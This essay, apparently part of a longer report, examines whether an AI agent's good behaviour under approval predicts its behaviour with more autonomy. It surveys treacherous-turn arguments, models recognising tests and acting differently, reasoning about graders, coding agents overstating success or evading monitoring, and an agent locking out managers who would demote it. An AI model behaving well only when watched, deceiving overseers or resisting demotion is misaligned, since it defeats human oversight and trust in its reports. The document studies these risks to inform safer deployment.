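Among the three organisations, this is the clearest example of withholding more autonomy from a system before the public was exposed to it. The reason was also a good one, because staying within scope is what matters when nobody approves each action, and an agent can fail at it while doing excellent work. Outsiders cannot tell how close the decision was, because OpenAI has not published what rate of straying outside scope it would have accepted. Another company, or OpenAI under more commercial pressure, could therefore look at similar results and go ahead.

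### Who could promote, and who saw the evidence

| | Utah's renewals | California's driverless cars | OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on more autonomy | The state's AI office | Two state agencies | OpenAI |
| Who produced the main evidence | Doctronic's doctors | The car companies | OpenAI |
| What outsiders saw | Summary results; an independent review began after launch | Reports on mileage and crashes, insurance claims, and the cars on the street | Some tests by a government institute; METR's investigation after the Hugging Face attack |
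| Numerical pass mark | None in the first agreement; 95% agreement in later pilots | None for crashes in 2023 | None published for staying within scope |
| Who can take autonomy away | The state, at any time | The DMV, at once | OpenAI |

OpenAI knew the most about its own systems but also had the most to gain from releasing them. The California regulators had no commercial interest, but in October 2023 they knew less than Cruise did. Utah is trying to address both the conflict of interest and the lack of information by having a state office make the decision and outside evaluators check the company's figures, though the evaluators joined nine months after the first pilot started.

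A public regulator can have its own reasons to hurry. In its announcement, Utah presented the pilot as a national model and quoted Doctronic's co-chief executive, who hoped other states would follow. Officials who have publicly called the pilot a model may find it awkward to report that it failed. The state denies any interest in the company's success, and its willingness to leave the pilot in the first stage supports this. Still, it would be useful to have an evaluator who can publish without the state's permission.

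Outsiders could also see some of the driverless cars' mistakes for themselves. Anyone in San Francisco could watch a car block a fire engine, and a school district in Texas could count illegal passes from its own cameras. Mistakes are harder to see when an AI renews prescriptions or works inside a company. A patient who gets the wrong drug may never connect it with the AI, and the record of what a company's agent did is in that company's logs. Operators therefore have to disclose more about systems that outsiders can't easily observe.

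The shop is closer to Utah than to California in this respect. Its customers will complain about a refund that is too small, but probably not about one that is too large. A monthly percentage from the supplier therefore isn't enough for the head of finance to decide on the agent's next stage. The shop should show the head of finance the refunds themselves, including a random sample of those that nobody questioned.

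## Does good behaviour under restriction predict good behaviour without it?

The refunds that the head of finance reads will mostly date from a stage when a clerk could still stop a payment. To use them as evidence about what the agent will do alone, the shop has to accept four premises:

1. The restricted stage presents situations like the ones the agent will meet later.
2. The agent responds to the same situation in the same way at both stages.
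3. It doesn't behave differently because somebody is watching or testing it.
4. The selection process rewarded good conduct and didn't merely teach the agent to pass.

A longer trial doesn't repair a false premise, because it only adds evidence about how the agent behaves under approval.

### New permissions, new mistakes

An agent that hid nothing can still fail after promotion, because it can now do things that were impossible before. The refund agent can now pay customers without a clerk, which is its first irreversible action. Suppose that in 4% of cases it submits a refund, rereads the complaint, notices that the amount is wrong and submits a corrected one. This was harmless at the approval stage, because the correction replaced the first submission in the queue and the clerk saw only the corrected amount. After promotion, the billing system pays the first submission at once and rejects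 the correction, because the shop allows only one refund per order. If the agent's error rate under approval was 2%, it is now about 6%, and eight more customers a day get the wrong amount.

The shop could have found the problem in an afternoon by running the agent on old complaints with a copy of the billing system that pays immediately in pretend money. No clerk had overlooked anything, and another year of approvals wouldn't have uncovered it. A copy like this is the best protection against ordinary failures of the first premise, but it includes only the situations somebody thought of, and it can't show how customers will behave once they discover that no clerk reads their claims.

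The second premise can fail because promotion usually changes the agent's instructions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) describes a test in which Claude models did routine tasks in a simulated computer with weak boundaries and something useful outside them. Recent models went outside, tried to, or looked there in between a fifth and a third of the scenarios, though they rarely misused what they found. When the instructions described the boundary and its rules, the rate fell to about 2% or less. So if the shop promotes its agent and deletes the paragraph about which actions need a clerk because it seems out of date, the agent's behaviour may change more than the shop intended.

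### Learning to pass

Selection can make the fourth premise false even if nobody cheats. Suppose the seller writes 20 versions of the agent's instructions, all with a true error rate of 5%, and tests each on the same 100 old complaints. There is a 92% chance that the best-scoring version makes two errors or fewer. If the seller delivers that version and quotes its score, the shop will expect an error rate of 2% or less and get 5%. Testing that version on new complaints would reveal the difference.

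Repeated selection can also produce behaviour that appears only during tests. *Treacherous turns in the wild* (Muehlhauser, 2021) describes an experiment with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and evolve. When the experimenter tested how fast they replicated, the organisms evolved to "play dead" during the test and sped up again afterwards. This behaviour evolved without any planning or awareness of the test, because variants that stayed still during it survived.

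Developers who train a model until it passes a safety test are selecting for good scores, as is a shop that keeps editing its agent until the correction rate falls. The resulting agent may behave well in general or only in conditions like the test, and its score doesn't distinguish the two.

### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a more deliberate version in 2014, in a passage that Muehlhauser quotes. One proposal for making a superintelligent AI safe was to watch it in a sandbox, a closed environment where it could do no harm, and release it only if it cooperated. Bostrom objected that an unfriendly AI would also cooperate in order to be released. He called its later change in behaviour a *treacherous turn*.

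This argument needs several assumptions about the system:

- It has a goal that conflicts with what its operators want.
- The goal extends beyond the current task, so waiting can pay off.
- It understands that its conduct now affects what it may do later.
- It can behave well enough to pass, and can tell when it no longer has to.

An agent that only tries to finish the current complaint does not meet the second condition. If it also has no memory, each run would have to arrive at the same plan separately. Copies of one model might do this, but that is a lot to assume of a refund agent. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, includes a version that requires less deceit. A weak agent may cooperate because trading with others is the best way to get what it wants, then stop when it becomes strong enough to take it.

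If an agent could behave well only under review, a clean record under review can't rule that out. Suppose a shop starts out 80% sure that its agent never fails, with a 19% chance that it fails on 2% of refunds and a 1% chance that it behaves perfectly only under review. After 598 clean refunds under review, the shop can almost rule out the agent that fails on 2% of refunds. The chance that the agent never fails rises from 80% to 98.8%, and the chance that it behaves only under review rises from 1% to 1.2%. More approvals won't lower that second chance, because an agent that behaves only under review produces the same log as one that never fails.

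Nobody knows how to estimate that 1%, and it matters much more in some deployments than in others. If the shop caps refunds at $10,000 a day, a 1.2% chance of the worst case means an expected loss of $120 for each day it fails to notice. Most businesses would accept that, but the same probability would be intolerable for a system whose first serious failure left no chance to recover.

### A step that nobody can rehearse

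In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers have to make an AI trustworthy before it is able to kill them, using methods that will still work after it is able to. Developers can learn from failed experiments in the earlier period, but a failed experiment in the later one would kill them.

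Yudkowsky and Soares compare testing an AI under restriction to making a co-worker, Bob, the mock dictator of a town to find out whether he should be dictator of the country. Bob knows that the townspeople can still beat him up and deny him the job, so his conduct there is poor evidence of what he would do with an army. The argument doesn't require an agent that schemes in advance, because Bob may sincerely mean to govern well and discover other wishes only once the army obeys him.

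Researchers could try to trick a weaker AI into believing that it had a chance to seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI weak enough to fool, which has only heard about a weapon, is in a different position from one that has built a real weapon and understands it in detail. Researchers might also learn to read an AI's thinking and predict what it would do with a real opportunity, but the prediction would depend on a theory of how minds change as they become more capable. The first true test of that theory would come when a more capable AI had a real chance to seize power, and a wrong prediction would then be dangerous.

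A plan to fix mistakes afterwards may not help. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* describes Viking 1, a lander that NASA built to accept software updates by radio from Earth. In 1982, engineers sent an update to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and NASA never regained contact. An agent that controls the shop's access rights could similarly lock managers out of the account they need to demote it.

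The argument is persuasive about what tests can establish, but it doesn't show that the untested step will go badly. To reach that conclusion, Yudkowsky and Soares need further claims, chiefly that nobody understands AI well enough to get it right the first time. They accept that engineers with strong theories sometimes succeed on the first try. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* grants that an AI takeover is plausible but rejects Yudkowsky's view that it is more than 98% likely.

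The arguments differ in how much they assume about the agent:

| Why good conduct might stop | What the agent must want | What it must foresee | Would a trial with pretend permissions reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new permission creates a new situation | Nothing unusual | Nothing | Usually, if the trial includes the situation |
| Selection taught it to pass | Nothing unusual | Nothing | Only if the trial differs from the tests used for selection |
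| Treacherous turn | Something its operators oppose, beyond the current task | That good behaviour now brings more freedom later | Not if it suspects a trial |
| Real power changes what it does | Something that real power would let it get | Nothing in advance; it must recognise the opportunity when it comes | Only as far as pretend power resembles real power |

### Do models behave differently in tests?

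Experiments can partly check the third premise. Models can recognise many tests. A 2025 study by MATS, a training programme, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave nine models 1,000 transcripts and asked which came from evaluations. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. The models also mistook some other transcripts for tests.

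In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI and Apollo Research tracked this kind of awareness in OpenAI's o3 model during a period when OpenAI was rewarding the model for solving hard problems and hadn't yet begun its safety training. At the start, the model's written reasoning mentioned a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) in 2% of samples from such tests. By the end, it did so in 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests.

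The figure counts only what the model wrote down, so the true level of awareness could be higher. On tests of ability, the share stayed at zero throughout. And misconduct didn't fall as awareness rose. In many of the alignment tests it stayed high or increased, which is not what one would expect from a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test. (Earlier experiments by the same group did find that such reasoning affected how often the finished o3 misbehaved.)

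One of their tests tempts the model to falsify a log. Between the end of that training period and o3's release, the misconduct rate on this test fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Reasoning about graders and monitors, which OpenAI calls *metagaming*, fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned to be honest for good reasons, or to stop writing down its reasoning about graders. OpenAI couldn't tell which, and a shop with only a log of good decisions couldn't either.

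In more recent work at OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) directly compares how well agents respect warnings they come across during long tasks in tests and in real use. All six models did worse in the test than in comparable real work, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models' reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

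The explanation seems to be that models misjudged the test's purpose. Models that realised it was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% for those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they treated the warnings as the attack. When Hsu and Arnesen told models that they were being evaluated, scores did not change significantly. Telling them the right purpose raised scores substantially, and telling them the wrong one lowered scores substantially. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and the sample was small, with six models from one company.

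A refund agent could make the same mistake. Testers add the note "fraud team investigating, do not pay" to an order. If the agent thinks the testers are checking whether stray text can influence it, it ignores the note and pays, though it would have obeyed the same note in ordinary work.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety scores become optimistic upper bounds. Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest the opposite. A third experiment, by researchers at TCS Research and KIIT Bhubaneswar, supports the warning. They gave ten mostly older models everyday dilemmas, a rule to follow and a hint about whether anyone might monitor the answers. Fadelli reports in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* that the models followed the rule more often when they might be monitored, by about 5 to 50 percentage points depending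 on the model. The experiment tested multiple-choice answers, not agents' actions. Still, the results together mean that the shop can't simply subtract ten points from a test score to correct for awareness, because the score could be too high or too low.

Published figures for the newest models describe evaluation awareness better than its effect. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal state to look for cases where Claude Mythos 5.2 treated a situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. It found them in 43% of its automated audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of whether this made those choices better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because readers need that estimate to adjust the other results.

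### Small steps and early failures

Defenders of gradual deployment reply that restrictions can be loosened in small steps. If the shop doubles the agent's daily limit each time, a surprise on any day costs at most twice what the shop was already risking, even if the agent has been waiting for a chance to misbehave. The cap limits the damage whether or not the agent's past conduct predicted it, so small steps are useful even if the third premise is false.

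Some steps, however, can't be tried on a small scale. If an agent deletes even a quarter of the only copy of a database, the loss is permanent. Two permissions together can also allow something that neither allows alone. An agent that can edit customers' bank details but can't make payments can't move money, and one that can pay only the account on file can't send money to strangers. An agent with both permissions can pay anyone. Ten permissions make 45 pairs, and an eleventh adds ten more, so adding a single permission may let an agent do many new things at once.

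*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* disputes the idea of a single threshold after which recovery is impossible, and argues that experience with AI so far doesn't suggest one. A comment on the essay replies that even if failures progress continuously from ones people can learn from to ones that kill them, people still have to generalise from the first kind to the second. The comment's argument is stronger. As *Irretrievability* points out, Germany's army crossed the Ardennes in 1940 one battalion after another, and France still had no time to rebuild its defences. But experience so far does count against the claim that problems will stay invisible until it is too late.

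Many problems are visible early. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for the research group Transluce. About 2% contained severe overstatement of success and about 2% contained severe evasion of monitoring, though the two groups may overlap. One agent said it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one of them. The agents that broke out of their tests in 2026 also did so before anyone had promoted them to greater autonomy. Developers can learn from such cases. OpenAI turned failures of its long-horizon model into new tests and found that improving the model's performance on them made it safer in later use.

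This does not work for failures that leave no trace in the records, or for an agent that deliberately avoids early mistakes. It can also undermine itself because, as OpenAI warns, developers turn the misbehaviour they catch into tests and then improve the model until it passes. If a model misbehaves only when it correctly judges that nobody is monitoring, that habit can survive repeated corrections, much as the digital organisms survived theirs.

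### Tests that resemble ordinary work

Developers can make tests harder for a model to tell from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. The new model mentioned being tested about as rarely as models do in real use. In 13 comparisons where the rate of some misbehaviour later changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

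The method was less successful at forecasting actual rates. In 11 of 20 categories for GPT-5.4, it beat the simple assumption that rates would not change, but it was no more accurate overall. The actual rate of one kind of deception about using a calculator was 35.2 cases per 100,000 replies, about 21 times the predicted 1.7. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. Tools that depend on outside records are especially hard to simulate.

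The shop's shadow mode is nearly the same method, and it also ends before the agent makes its first real payment. At later stages, the shop can add unannounced, invented complaints to the live queue and have the billing system withhold the money without alerting the agent. The shop needs to replace these complaints regularly because, as OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) points out, an environment that looks realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

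*Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) considers a system that always acts as if it is in a test unless it is certain that it isn't. Even a perfectly realistic test wouldn't catch this system, because it would behave well in every test. The paper suggests instead making real work look more like a test, so that the system always has some doubt. It offers this as an idea for discussion and not as a result. The doubt might keep an untrustworthy refund agent honest for years, since the agent has little to gain from any one refund, but it would be a much weaker deterrent if the agent ever saw a gain large enough to justify the risk.

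### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can also look for signs of test recognition in a model's internal activity rather than its writing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) did this for six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. For every model, a simple classifier could partly detect from this activity whether the model was in a test, with a best score above 0.7. A score of 0.7 means that, given one test and one real case, the classifier ranks them correctly seven times in ten. The internal activity therefore contains some information about whether the model is in a test, but the classifier is too unreliable for deciding whether to trust an individual run.

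The researchers also found that altering the internal signal changed the models' behaviour. A supplier could measure what cheema says is missing by running a test with and without the recognition signal turned down and comparing the results. If the agent's decisions stay the same, the third premise is more believable for that test.

Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic doesn't want to depend on realistic tests alone. The company thinks its models may recognise tests more often than it can measure, so it also uses separate lines of evidence, such as monitoring in real use. Evidence from a model's internals has the same weakness, because a method that misses some test recognition can't suppress all of it. A model can also recognise a test without planning to misbehave outside one, so the strength of the recognition signal doesn't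 prove whether the model's intent is good or bad.

The shop can't do any of this with a model it rents from another company. It would have to ask the supplier for the results, and ask again after every update, because a signal researchers have learned to interpret in one model may mean something else in the next version.
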